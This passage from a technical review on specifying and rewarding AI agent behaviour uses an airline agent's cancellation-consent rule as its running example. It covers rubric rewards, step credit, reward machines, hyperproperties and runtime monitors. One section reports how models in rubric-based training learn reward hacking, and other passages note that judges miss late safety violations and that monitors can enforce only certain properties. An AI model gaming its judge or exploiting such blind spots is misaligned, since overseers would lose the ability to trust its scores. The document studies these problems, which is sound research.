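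The probabilities in this formula depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt would leave them unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero and no threshold that means "acceptable". A reply that scores 3.1 can be ranked above one that scores lower, but the scores don't show whether the airline permits either reply.

The comparisons also don't record why people chose as they did. Someone who prefers the second bereavement reply for its kindness produces the same data as someone who prefers it for its length. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such reward models tend to reward superficial features such as length and formatting, and that they need many comparisons.

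### A rubric for one airline reply

Gunjal and colleagues replace the single impression with a rubric for each prompt. A language model acts as judge and decides whether the response meets each criterion j, so c_j is 1 or 0. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

`reward = (w_1 c_1 + … + w_k c_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)`

The rubrics use four labels, with weights of 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for "pitfall". A response meets a pitfall criterion by avoiding the error it describes.

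Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation R, and the agent replies: "I can cancel R and refund $240 to your card. Shall I go ahead?" An invented rubric might score it like this:

| Criterion | Label | Weight | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct refund | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Asks for confirmation before cancelling | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
| Says when the refund will arrive | Optional | 0.3 | No |
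| Avoids promises that the fare rules exclude | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

The reward is 2.6/2.9, or 0.90. If the agent instead cancels at once and writes, "I've cancelled R, and you'll get $240 back within a week," it loses the 0.7 for confirmation but gains the 0.3 for timing, and scores 0.76. Relabelling confirmation as essential lowers that score to 0.69. A weighted average can penalise skipping consent heavily, but good work on other criteria still offsets part of the penalty.

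Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the scores. Their best version gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one rating from 1 to 10. Compared with training on ratings made without a rubric, it achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and of 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

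Rubrics written for each prompt worked better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise". In a further test on HealthBench, training with rubrics written by people gave a score of 34.8%. Rubrics that a model wrote with access to a good answer gave 35.9%, and those it wrote without one gave 32.0%. A model can therefore write useful rubrics, but it writes better ones when it has a good answer to work from.

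### Published behaviour documents

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces rubric rewards back to Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022. The method used a fixed list of general principles to guide training on every prompt.

Companies now publish much longer documents in ordinary language, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. In a method called deliberative alignment, OpenAI gave a judge model the relevant safety policies and trained another model on the judge's scores. The documents also cover conduct during an exchange. Under Anthropic's constitution, for example, Claude should take special care before destructive actions, when a pause for human confirmation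 is most likely to be worthwhile. This advice resembles the airline's rule, but the judge must decide which actions are destructive and when a pause is worth the delay.

### Scoring the two airline runs

Like *τ-bench*'s check on messages, a rubric applied only to the agent's messages can't distinguish the two example runs if the wording is the same. In both runs, the description of the cancellation scores 0.90 and the final report is accurate and polite.

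Even a judge that reads the whole run, with a rubric that mentions consent, has to interpret "stop asking and get on with it". It may count this as consent, and the customer might too, but the airline asked for an explicit yes. Preference data could make this worse. If impatient customers supplied the comparisons, many would choose the agent that went ahead without one, and a reward model trained on their choices would reward agents for breaking the airline's rule.

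### CollabLLM and the effect on later turns

To reward useful clarifying questions, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a response by how the conversation is likely to go afterwards. For a response m at some point in the conversation and a user with goal g:

`MR(m) = average of R*(whole conversation, g) over likely continuations after m`

`R* = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement`

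Here MR stands for "multiturn-aware reward", tokens are the word-pieces that models read and write, and λ sets the penalty for long conversations. Task success is measured by comparing the final result with a reference solution, and a model judge scores engagement. To estimate the average, the program simulates a few turns with a second language model playing the user, who has the goal g but may express it poorly, and then scores the resulting conversations.

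Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and tested it with simulated users on three tasks. Their comparison included the same model with a prompt encouraging it to ask questions.

| Model | Document similarity | Code passing tests | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM, best on average | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

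The paper's headline figure of 18.5% better task performance is an average of relative gains. The absolute gains over the prompted model are 1.8 to 4 points. Interactivity rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 in document writing, but a model judge assigned those scores, and the training reward included a similar judgement. Better evidence comes from a study in which 201 people wrote documents with different assistants. CollabLLM raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. In document writing, looking ahead also worked better than applying the same kinds of reward to the immediate response.

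For the airline, this reward could train an agent to ask which of two reservations the customer means. The protocol requires the agent to confirm every cancellation with the customer, but whether the reward trains it to do so depends on the simulated customers. If they always want the cancellation they ask for, an agent that cancels at once succeeds with fewer tokens and scores higher than one that asks first. If some change their minds when they hear the refund amount, asking first prevents failures and may be worth the extra tokens.

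### Scores for whole runs

The rubrics in *RUBAS* cover an entire run and have four parts: the agent's choice of tools, the arguments it passes to them, the safety of its responses, and its helpfulness. Loye and colleagues check nearly all the criteria with ordinary programs, which can determine whether the agent called a required tool or followed a required order. Only the criterion for refusals needs a model judge. If the agent breaks a criterion marked as strict, the whole part receives a penalty score.

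On four safety tests, this training reduced the average risk score of Qwen3-8B from 52.7% to 15.9%. A simpler reward based on fixed rules reduced it to 24.2%. The model's accuracy at calling tools fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. With the larger Qwen3-14B, the rubrics had little advantage over the fixed rules (24.8% against 26.4%).

A criterion about the order of tool calls is already a small protocol, except that breaking it costs points instead of blocking the call. But a single number for a long run doesn't show the model which step to change. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, demonstrated the problem with an agent that searches once and then answers. They compared three rewards:

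- With a reward for the final answer only, the agent stopped using the search tool and got no answers exactly right.
- With rewards for the search and the answer added into one number, it got 33% right.
- With separate rewards for each turn, it got 50% right.

Wei and colleagues' per-turn version of GRPO has to sample alternatives at every turn, so the number of runs it needs grows exponentially with the number of turns. With 8 samples per turn, a ten-turn task would need 8⁹ runs, or about 134 million. They also train with per-turn rewards using PPO, another algorithm, which avoids this branching by learning to estimate how well a run will go.

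### Credit for individual steps

*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) also avoids the branching. A judge reads each finished run once, marks each criterion as passed, failed or not applicable, and names the steps responsible. With p passes and f failures, the run's reward is (p − f)/(p + f). Training reinforces the steps cited for passes if the run did better than the others in its group, and discourages the steps cited for failures if it did worse.

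Suppose the judge fails the airline run where the agent cancelled without consent on a criterion about confirmation, and cites the cancel call. If the run scored below its group's average, training discourages that call and leaves the lookup alone. But if the other runs were even worse, the run has a positive advantage, and the method never discourages any step in such a run. Training would then leave the cancel call alone too, or reinforce it if the judge also cited it as evidence that the agent cancelled the correct reservation.

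In their own tests of DRACO, Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 tasks from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, without telling the model whether it had succeeded. Its success rate on new tasks rose from 69.4% to 85.3%, compared with 80.0% when it was trained on the benchmark's pass-or-fail tests. Most of the gain came from having a rubric, since a fixed rubric without step credit reached 81.1%. On 97 banking tasks from *τ-bench*, which were not part of the training, success rose slightly, from 15.8% to 20.4%.

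*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) creates a new rubric for every step. One model produces three criteria for the current action and scores the action on each from −1 to 1. The average score is the step's reward. This model keeps learning during training, so its criteria can change as the agent starts to make different mistakes. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two documents, Qwen3-4B trained with this method answered 42.8% of questions exactly right. It reached 38.0% with a fixed rubric for the whole run and 41.0% with the best method that rewards only the answer. The lead over the answer-only method is nine of the test's 500 questions.

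ARCO's scoring model learns to make the step scores in a run add up to the final reward. This would be a problem for the airline if the final reward depended only on the database, because both example runs would then have the same total. To give the cancel call a lower score in the run without consent, the scoring model would have to give other steps in that run higher scores.

*Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that search the web and write reports. For each criterion in the report's rubric, the program keeps a list of the evidence found so far. A web page earns 0, 0.2 or 0.5 points for a criterion, depending on how much new support it adds, so repeated facts earn nothing. The agent averaged 61.7 points across four benchmarks, compared with 58.2 when only the final report was rewarded. Scoring pages without the lists lowered the average result on three of the benchmarks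 by 3.0 points.

The lists make a step's value depend on what came before it, as the state of a protocol does. But they record which evidence the agent has, not the order in which it must act. *TRCA* similarly gives a bonus the first time the agent meets a condition. If one condition were "the customer has confirmed", the agent would get the same bonus whether the customer confirmed before or after the cancellation, unless the condition specified the order.

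Most of these results come from search and from operating apps, where a step often has a visible effect. Conversation is harder because the quality of a turn in the middle is often ambiguous, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*. Their method uses the final scores of many conversations to learn how much each turn contributed, instead of defining turn quality with a rubric.

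### Plan-RewardBench and long runs

All these methods depend on a judge or reward model being able to tell a good run from a bad one. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) tests this ability with Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of runs. The runs in each pair share the same task and tools, and the evaluator has to pick the better one. The pairs come from four families: planning (484), recovering from errors (361), recognising that no available tool will help (275), and refusing unsafe requests (51).

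The benchmark includes scalar reward models, which give each run a single number, and general language models acting as judges. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Turns in the run | Model judges | Scalar reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

In these figures, model judges did better on the longest runs than on the shortest, which doesn't support the abstract's claim that performance degrades sharply on long runs. Both types of evaluator did best at 16 to 20 turns. Scalar reward models did decline after that, and were barely better than guessing on the longest runs. At least half the pairs about unhelpful tools have two turns or fewer, so the result for short runs partly reflects how hard that family is, as well as run length.

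The claim of a sharp decline is based on a separate graph of accuracy against input length, in which several evaluators score below chance on inputs longer than 32,000 tokens. But the longest single run in the benchmark has 29,622 tokens, so an input can exceed 32,000 only if it contains both runs of a pair. The average run has fewer than 7,000 tokens in every category, so few pairs can be that long, and the apparent decline probably depends on a few cases.

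The kinds of mistake judges make matter more for the airline. Wang and colleagues found that when a user changes a request partway through, weak judges often favour the agent that completes the original plan. They also found that judges often overlook a safety violation at the end of a run if many helpful turns came before it. The airline run without consent is similar, with several correct steps followed by one forbidden call. On the safety pairs, accuracy ranged from 40.7% to 84.8% among the general models, so the choice of judge makes a large difference.

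An unreliable judge can still be useful. In another test, an agent produced four attempts at each task and a judge picked one. Always taking the first attempt scored 48.7%, and always taking the best would have scored 61.5%. The best judge scored 55.1%, achieving about half the possible improvement.

### Gaming the rubric

Training puts more pressure on a judge than testing does, because the model changes to suit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a simple equation:

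`judge's score = true quality + bias + noise`

The bias may favour long answers, flattery, or claims that the answer is correct. A model can raise its score by increasing the bias term instead of the quality of its answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained a model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the judge had newly started to credit and gave the same responses to three stronger models. This table shows the share of new credits, by weight, that all three rejected:

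| Questions | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The most common error, in about a third of cases, was marking a two-part criterion as met when the response met only one part. The airline's rule also has two parts, since the agent must list the details and get a yes. A judge could therefore pass an agent that listed the details but never got the yes.

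GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where it scored both the training responses and the HealthBench evaluation. Part of the 31% gain may therefore come from the model adapting to that judge, though this wouldn't explain the gain on the multiple-choice test.

A stronger judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric is incomplete. After medical training with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked leading models to compare the trained model with the original. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

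The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether rebalancing the weights would help, and they trained only one model in each setting, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

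Researchers are trying several defences against rubric gaming. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to tailor its responses to one fixed list. It also tracks the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge. A constant bias in either judge wouldn't change the gap, so a widening gap is a sign of gaming. But this method can't add a criterion missing from the rubric, such as a penalty for cancelling without consent. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training begins.

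## What each kind of specification can express

A developer can repair an incomplete rubric by adding the missing criterion, as long as the form of the score can express it. For example, a score that depends only on the agent's latest step cannot express the airline's confirmation rule, whatever numbers the developer chooses. Protocols express the order of events well, but they have trouble with degrees of quality and with comparisons between customers.

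### A reward without memory

The standard way to score behaviour in reinforcement learning is a Markov reward, which gives each step a number that depends only on the state before the step, the action, and the state after it. The agent learns to maximise the sum of these numbers over the run, usually with a discount on later steps.

Suppose the agent has described the cancellation of reservation R. The customer answers, the agent looks up the booking once more, and then it either cancels R or keeps it. The run can end in four ways:

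1. yes, lookup, cancel
2. yes, lookup, keep
3. pushback, lookup, cancel
4. pushback, lookup, keep

The airline wants run 1 to score higher than run 2, because the customer agreed, and run 4 to score higher than run 3. Let the state consist of the booking data and the latest event. Before the last step, the state is the same in all four runs: R is booked and the agent has just looked it up. Runs 1 and 2 also earn the same rewards up to that point, as do runs 3 and 4, so only the last step can separate them:

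```
Run 1 above run 2 requires  r(cancel) > r(keep)
Run 4 above run 3 requires  r(keep) > r(cancel)
```

No numbers satisfy both lines. Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies both sides by the same factor. The developer could penalise every cancellation, but that would train an agent to refuse to cancel even for customers who have agreed.

The problem does not arise without the extra lookup, because the latest event is then the customer's answer. What a Markov reward can express therefore depends on what the state includes.

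### One remembered bit

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, supply the missing memory with a small transition system that runs alongside the agent. A reward machine has a finite set of states, one of them initial. Events move it from state to state, and its current state determines how it rewards the next step. Two states are enough for the airline:

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
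|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Customer says yes | Confirmed | 0 |
| Either | Any other customer message | Unconfirmed | 0 |
| Either | Lookup or keep | No change | 0 |
| Confirmed | Cancel | Unconfirmed | 1 |
| Unconfirmed | Cancel | Unconfirmed | −1 |

The four runs now score 1, 0, −1 and 0, as the airline wants. The reward is still Markov if the state includes the machine's state as well as the booking data.

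Sikaroudi uses nearly the same two states to withhold tools, but the reward machine leaves the cancel call available and deducts a point for misusing it. The same transition system can therefore serve as a protocol that restricts calls or as a reward function that scores them.

Because the developer writes the machine down, a learning algorithm can use its structure. After each action, Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the reward it would have earned in every other machine state, and train on those results too. An agent that cancels once after a customer pushes back would also learn that the same call earns a point after the customer says yes. This assumes that the environment reacts the same way whatever state the machine is in. Customers who never agreed are more likely to complain, so their attitude would have to be part of the environment's state.

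A reward machine can distinguish only finitely many kinds of history. It can enforce "at most three vouchers", with one state per voucher, but it can't compare two counts that may grow without limit. Tracking whether the customer has approved each of ten changes takes 1,024 (2¹⁰) states. Learning a machine from data is harder than writing one, and *FORM* (2025) notes that learning quickly becomes infeasible as the number of states or observable events increases.

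### Using the whole history

Developers who prefer scores can reply that nothing forces a reward to be Markov. A judge can read the entire conversation. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show how far this goes. Suppose a developer's preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories, satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory. Then some function u gives every history a value, and the reward for taking step t after history h can be:

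`r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)`

These rewards sum to the value of the whole run minus the value of an empty one, because the intermediate values cancel. A history-based reward can therefore express the confirmation rule and any other preference that satisfies the axioms.

Bowling and colleagues point out that this reward generally requires a complete memory of the history, and that a limited agent or observer may be unable to compute it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, add that such rewards are hard to learn because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible events per step, a 30-step run has 10³⁰ possible histories, all of which the reward machine sorts into two groups.

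A language model acting as judge doesn't need to be taught how to score each history separately, because it can generalise from what it knows about language. This makes scoring whole conversations practical. But a judge is harder to inspect than the five rows above. Anyone can read those rows to find out what happens when an agent cancels after pushback, whereas a developer has to test a judge on examples, and the results may not hold for longer or stranger conversations.

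### When a Markov reward is enough

Bowling and colleagues also identify exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. They add a fifth axiom to the usual four. With all five, the value of a history that begins with step t and continues as h is:

`u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)`

Here γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step. Since γ(t) can't be negative, an early step can weaken or remove a preference between two continuations, but can't reverse it. The confirmation rule requires a reversal, because cancelling is better after a yes and worse after pushback.

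Whether a Markov reward can express a task depends on what counts as a task. If the task is to follow one fixed policy, meaning one chosen action in each state, a Markov reward can always express it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives one that assigns +1 to the chosen action and −1 to any other. But the developer must already know the right action in every state, and the reward is of little use for ranking imperfect agents.

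Abel and colleagues consider richer tasks, such as a set of acceptable policies. In one example, an agent on a grid may pick any direction but must always move in that direction. No Markov reward can make exactly these four policies the best. They also generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets. An efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward or report that none exists.

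Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward to rank every policy correctly, since training rarely finds the best one. They prove limits for three kinds of task:

- **Several objectives.** A Markov reward can combine objectives only as a weighted sum. It can't give one objective strict priority over another, except in trivial cases.
- **Risk.** A cautious developer may prefer a reliable 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Given a reward that measures points, no second Markov reward reproduces the standard forms of risk aversion across all possible runs.
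- **Possibility.** "Always be able to return to the start" concerns what the agent could do, even if it never does it. For any one known environment, some reward expresses this, but no single reward does so in every environment.

The airline's version of the last task is "the customer can always reach a person". The formula that distinguished the open booking agent from the committed one was of the same kind.

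Strict priority is a problem even for a judge that reads whole runs. Suppose the judge gives 0 to any run without consent, 1 to a curt run with consent, and 2 to a kind run with consent. Every run with consent then scores higher than every run without it. But training maximises the average score, and a kind agent that skips consent in 10% of runs averages 1.8, while a curt agent that never skips it averages 1. The kind agent stays ahead until it skips consent in half its runs. Lowering the score for a violation to −100 lowers this break-even point to about 1%, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

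Continuity, one of the standard axioms, requires such a break-even point. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) highlights this kind of assumption, noting that a single reward can't represent goals that someone regards as incomparable or as having no common measure. The axiom is reasonable here, because most airlines would probably accept a one-in-a-billion risk of an unapproved cancellation in return for much kinder service. But someone has to choose the break-even risk, and a rubric weight such as 0.7 sets it without any discussion.

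### Seventeen formalisms compared

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways to state an objective, including Markov rewards, reward machines and temporal logic. Each turns an objective into a ranking of policies. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. They determine for all 289 ordered pairs whether the first formalism can express the second.

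Five of the formalisms can each express a ranking that the other four can't:

- reward machines;
- temporal logic, which ranks policies by the probability that a run satisfies a formula;
- the long-run average of a reward;
- rewards with an extra term for how the agent randomises its actions;
- a function applied to the expected total reward, such as a pass mark.

A simple example proves that temporal logic can't replace rewards. Suppose three agents, one kind, one curt and one rude, act in an environment without chance and never randomise. Each agent produces a single run, and a formula is either true or false of that run, so at least two of the agents tie. A Markov reward can rank all three by giving them 3, 2 and 1.

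Conversely, a reward machine can't rank agents the way the rule "never cancel without consent" does. An agent that serves customers forever, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of cancelling without consent each time, will almost certainly do so eventually, so its probability of satisfying the rule is 0. An agent that breaks the rule with every customer also gets 0, and only an agent with no chance of breaking it gets 1. The value a reward machine assigns changes gradually with the agent's probabilities, so it can't give all the imperfect agents the same value and the perfect one a higher value. An airline would often prefer the gradual measure, because breaking the rule with one customer in a thousand is much better than breaking it with all of them.

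Subramani and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, and stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. A language-model agent also uses earlier messages, so it meets these assumptions only if the entire prompt counts as the state. The findings that one formalism can't express another still hold for agents with memory, because a formalism that can't express a ranking of stationary policies still can't when there are more policies to rank. Some of the findings that one formalism can express another no longer hold. For example, one formalism near the top of the comparison ranks policies by how often they make each transition, discounted over time. It can't distinguish two agents with memory that make the same transitions equally often in a different order, whereas a reward machine can.

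The most expressive formalism in the comparison is a ranking of policies. It can express everything but is useless for training. Subramani and colleagues found no formalism that can express everything the others can and is also easy to optimise.

A temporal logic formula usually has to be translated into a reward before an agent can learn from it. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, explains that most methods turn the formula into an automaton, combine the automaton's states with those of the environment, and construct a reward for the combined system. Earlier methods that guaranteed the best policy needed impractical amounts of data, and Shao's method needs less.

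### Degrees and probabilities

A protocol can ban certain words or limit the agent to two clarifying questions, but it can't rank the traces it permits, as with the two bereavement replies. A developer could write ten rules and rank runs by how many they satisfy, but the ranking would then come from a score rather than a protocol.

Trade-offs are similarly hard to express in a protocol. Asking a customer more questions reduces the chance of a mistake but tries their patience, and the best number of questions depends on how serious the mistake would be. A protocol can set a limit for each type of change, but someone has to work out those limits, and even one that suits most customers will be wrong for some.

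Requirements about probabilities need different formulas from those used so far. "The agent settles at least 95% of complaints within ten messages" isn't true or false of one conversation. Some temporal logics can state such requirements about a system as a whole. Subramani and colleagues show that no average of scores for individual runs can express a pure threshold, where reaching 95% matters and exceeding it adds nothing to the score. If a settled complaint scores more than an unsettled one, settling 99% of complaints always gives a higher average than settling 95%.

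### Requirements that compare runs

Suppose two customers hold the same type of ticket and miss their flights for the same reason, but the agent waives the fee for one and charges the other. The airline's policy leaves waivers to the agent's discretion, so both runs comply, and only comparing them reveals the fault.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a general account of such requirements. Whereas an ordinary property is a set of permitted traces, a hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, with each system represented by all its traces together. For the airline:

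```
For every two traces t and t' of the system:
    if same_case(t, t') then same_decision(t, t')
```

A score for individual runs can't express this either. Suppose every customer has the same case, and a run scores x if the agent waives the fee and y if it charges. Waiving for everyone averages x, charging everyone averages y, and deciding by coin toss averages the midpoint. The midpoint can't be lower than both x and y, so no choice of scores ranks both consistent policies above the coin toss. The same problem arises within a single run for Abel and colleagues' agent, which must keep to one direction. A reward machine could solve it there by storing the first move, but each customer has a separate run, so the memory would have to extend across conversations.

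Checking whether an agent keeps a secret also involves comparing its replies in different cases. A caller might ask whether a Ms Lee is on tonight's flight, and the agent might reply "I can't discuss other passengers" when she is and "I can't find that name" when she isn't. A caller who knows both replies learns the answer from either one, even though the first looks discreet on its own. Noninterference rules this out by requiring that secret data make no difference to what an outsider observes. Garby and colleagues proved a version of this guarantee for LLMbda.

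Clarkson and Schneider show that removing options from a system, which is always safe for an ordinary property, can break a hyperproperty. Their example is a system that unpredictably chooses whether to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit is a valid refinement because it only removes options, but it reveals the secret. A tool that refines protocols could break a hyperproperty in the same way.

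Newer temporal logics can refer to several traces at once, so a formal specification can state requirements that compare traces, such as equal treatment of customers with different names. Testing these requirements takes more than one run. An evaluator could repeat a conversation with only the customer's name changed, then compare the decisions. Because language models sample their replies, the evaluator would need many repetitions to tell unequal treatment from chance.

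### What a monitor can enforce

Stating a requirement is easier than enforcing it. Fred Schneider, who had earlier defined liveness with Bowen Alpern, asked which security policies a program can enforce if it watches another program's steps and halts it before a violation. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), shows that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The argument relies on what information the monitor has:

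1. It observes one run, so its decision can't depend on what happens in other runs. This excludes hyperproperties.
2. It has no information about the future, and the run could end at any moment. It must therefore stop an unacceptable run even if a later step would have put things right.
3. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps.

Under these conditions, the monitor stops every forbidden run after a finite number of steps, so the policy is a safety property. The confirmation rule is a safety property, but the promise that every confirmed change eventually goes through isn't.

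A deadline turns that promise into a safety property. If confirmed changes must go through within ten minutes, a violation happens at a definite moment. Schneider does the same for access to a shared resource by setting a maximum waiting time. But a monitor can't enforce some safety properties. Halting the agent after nine minutes doesn't make the change, and the monitor can't stop time from passing. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues therefore distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A customer's messages are in the second group, so a monitor can't stop someone from typing a card number into the chat, although it can keep the number from reaching the model.

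A monitor that can also hold back actions and insert new ones can enforce some requirements that aren't safety properties. For the airline, ordinary code could carry out a confirmed change whenever the agent fails to. Current systems for language-model agents enforce less. In a review of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues found that runtime monitoring was the most mature form of enforcement, but that its guarantees covered only single steps or short stretches of a run.

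The table below compares what each kind of specification can state. It assumes that the log records all messages and tool calls. A "yes" doesn't mean that checking is reliable, or that any agent can meet the requirement with every customer.

| Desired behaviour | Protocol | Score for one response | Score for a whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm before acting | Yes | If the judge receives the customer's answer | Yes |
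| Stop when told | Yes, and a monitor can enforce it | If the judge receives the instruction | Yes |
| Finish what the customer confirmed | Yes, but a monitor that only halts runs can't enforce it | Only for the last response | Yes |
| Ask when unsure | Only if some event marks the uncertainty | Yes | Yes, including whether the question helped |
| Let the customer reach a person at any time | Yes, as a step that must stay available | No | Only in runs where a customer tries |
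| Stay consistent within a conversation | If the log records claims in a comparable form | If the judge receives the earlier claims | Yes |
| Treat like customers alike | Only with a rule that compares runs | No | No, unless the judge compares runs |
| Keep other passengers' bookings secret | Direct disclosure only, unless a rule compares runs | Direct disclosure only | Direct disclosure only |
| Be tactful | Only minimum standards, such as banned words | Yes | Yes |

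## Turning conversation into events a protocol can check

The airline's confirmation rule refers to the event yes(c), the customer's agreement to a change c, but a chat log contains only what the customer typed. Before a monitor can check the rule, someone has to decide which events the text contains. A mistake at that stage makes the verdict wrong, however good the monitor is.

### "Yes, but not that one"

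Suppose a customer with two reservations, R and S, asks to cancel "my Denver flight". The agent describes the cancellation of R and asks whether to go ahead. The customer replies, "Yes, but not that one." The customer has refused the cancellation of R and probably requested the cancellation of S. The agent hasn't described the cancellation of S yet, so for now it isn't allowed to cancel either reservation.

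Getting from the reply to this verdict takes four steps:

| Step | Correct result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Record the message | The full reply, its sender and the question it answers | A summary keeps only "the customer said yes" |
| Identify the act | A refusal and a new request | A keyword search finds "yes" and records consent |
| Link it to a change | The refusal concerns R and the request concerns S | The program treats the request for S as consent to a change the agent never described |
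| Apply the rule | Neither cancellation is allowed yet | The formula accepts a yes to any booking |

A temporal-logic monitor performs only the last step. A simple keyword test, like the one in Concordat, could unlock the cancellation tool here.

The errors also differ in how much harm they do. If the program misses a yes, the agent asks again, but if it records a yes that the customer never gave, the customer may lose a booking. The program should therefore be able to label a reply "unclear", and the protocol should then require the agent to ask again.

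### Messages that carry their own type

In the 1990s, researchers designed languages in which software agents labelled their own messages. They drew on speech act theory, which treats speaking as a kind of action, such as asking, promising or permitting. A message in KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) has a type such as `ask-if` or `tell`, a sender, a receiver, content and an identifier that links a reply to its question. A customer's program using such a language could have sent a refusal that named R, so the message would not have needed interpretation.

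The designers still had to define what each message type meant. Labrou and Finin's *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* defines the types by the agents' mental states. Before agent A can send `tell(A, B, X)` to agent B, A must believe X and know that B wants to know about it. Afterwards, B knows that A believes X. The paper also gives a grammar of permitted conversations, in which a `tell` can answer an `ask-if` if the content and identifiers match. An observer can check from the messages alone whether a conversation follows the grammar, but not whether the agents hold the required beliefs.

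A later standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) had the same weakness. Singh (2018) points out in *Service-Oriented Computing* that a FIPA agent that informs another of something must believe the other doesn't already know it. Suppose an airline's agent repeats the refund amount to a customer who has just read it. Whether the agent broke the standard depends on what it believed about the customer, which the log doesn't show. Access to the agent's code might not settle this. Singh argues in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that current theories of mental states don't determine a program's beliefs uniquely, even for someone who knows how the program works.

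### Commitments instead of beliefs

Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. A commitment has a debtor who makes it, a creditor to whom the debtor owes it, a group whose rules apply, and a condition p. Some of the basic meanings are:

- **inform(x, y, p):** x commits to y that p is true.
- **promise(x, y, p):** x commits to y that p will eventually happen.
- **permit(x, y, p):** x commits to y that p may happen.

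Each message also commits its sender to being sincere and to being entitled to send it. Being entitled to send `permit` means having the authority to release the receiver from a commitment not to act. An impostor who agrees to cancel R therefore breaks a commitment, whatever the agent believed about the impostor's identity.

Conventions can determine when someone has sent a message. In Singh's examples, raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid, and pressing "submit" on a website counts as authorising a charge, regardless of what the person intended. An airline could announce that pressing a button labelled "Cancel reservation R" counts as yes(R). Some customers will press it by mistake, but nobody has to guess whether the event occurred.

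Singh also criticises protocols that only put symbols in order. If a formula requires yes(c) before do(c) but nobody has stated what a yes commits anyone to, any other symbol would work as well. Commitments supply that meaning, but they don't help to interpret a customer's written reply, because Singh's languages make the type of each message explicit and customers don't label their replies by type.

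### BSPL and Ahoy

BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language, specifies what information each message needs and creates, instead of listing the messages in order. The sender must already have every item marked `in`, and the message creates every item marked `out`. A third label, `nil`, marks items the sender must not have. Here is an invented protocol for the airline, with its header left out:

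```
Agent -> Customer: describe[out ID, out change, out refund]
Customer -> Agent: agree[in ID, in change, in refund,
                         out consent, out answer]
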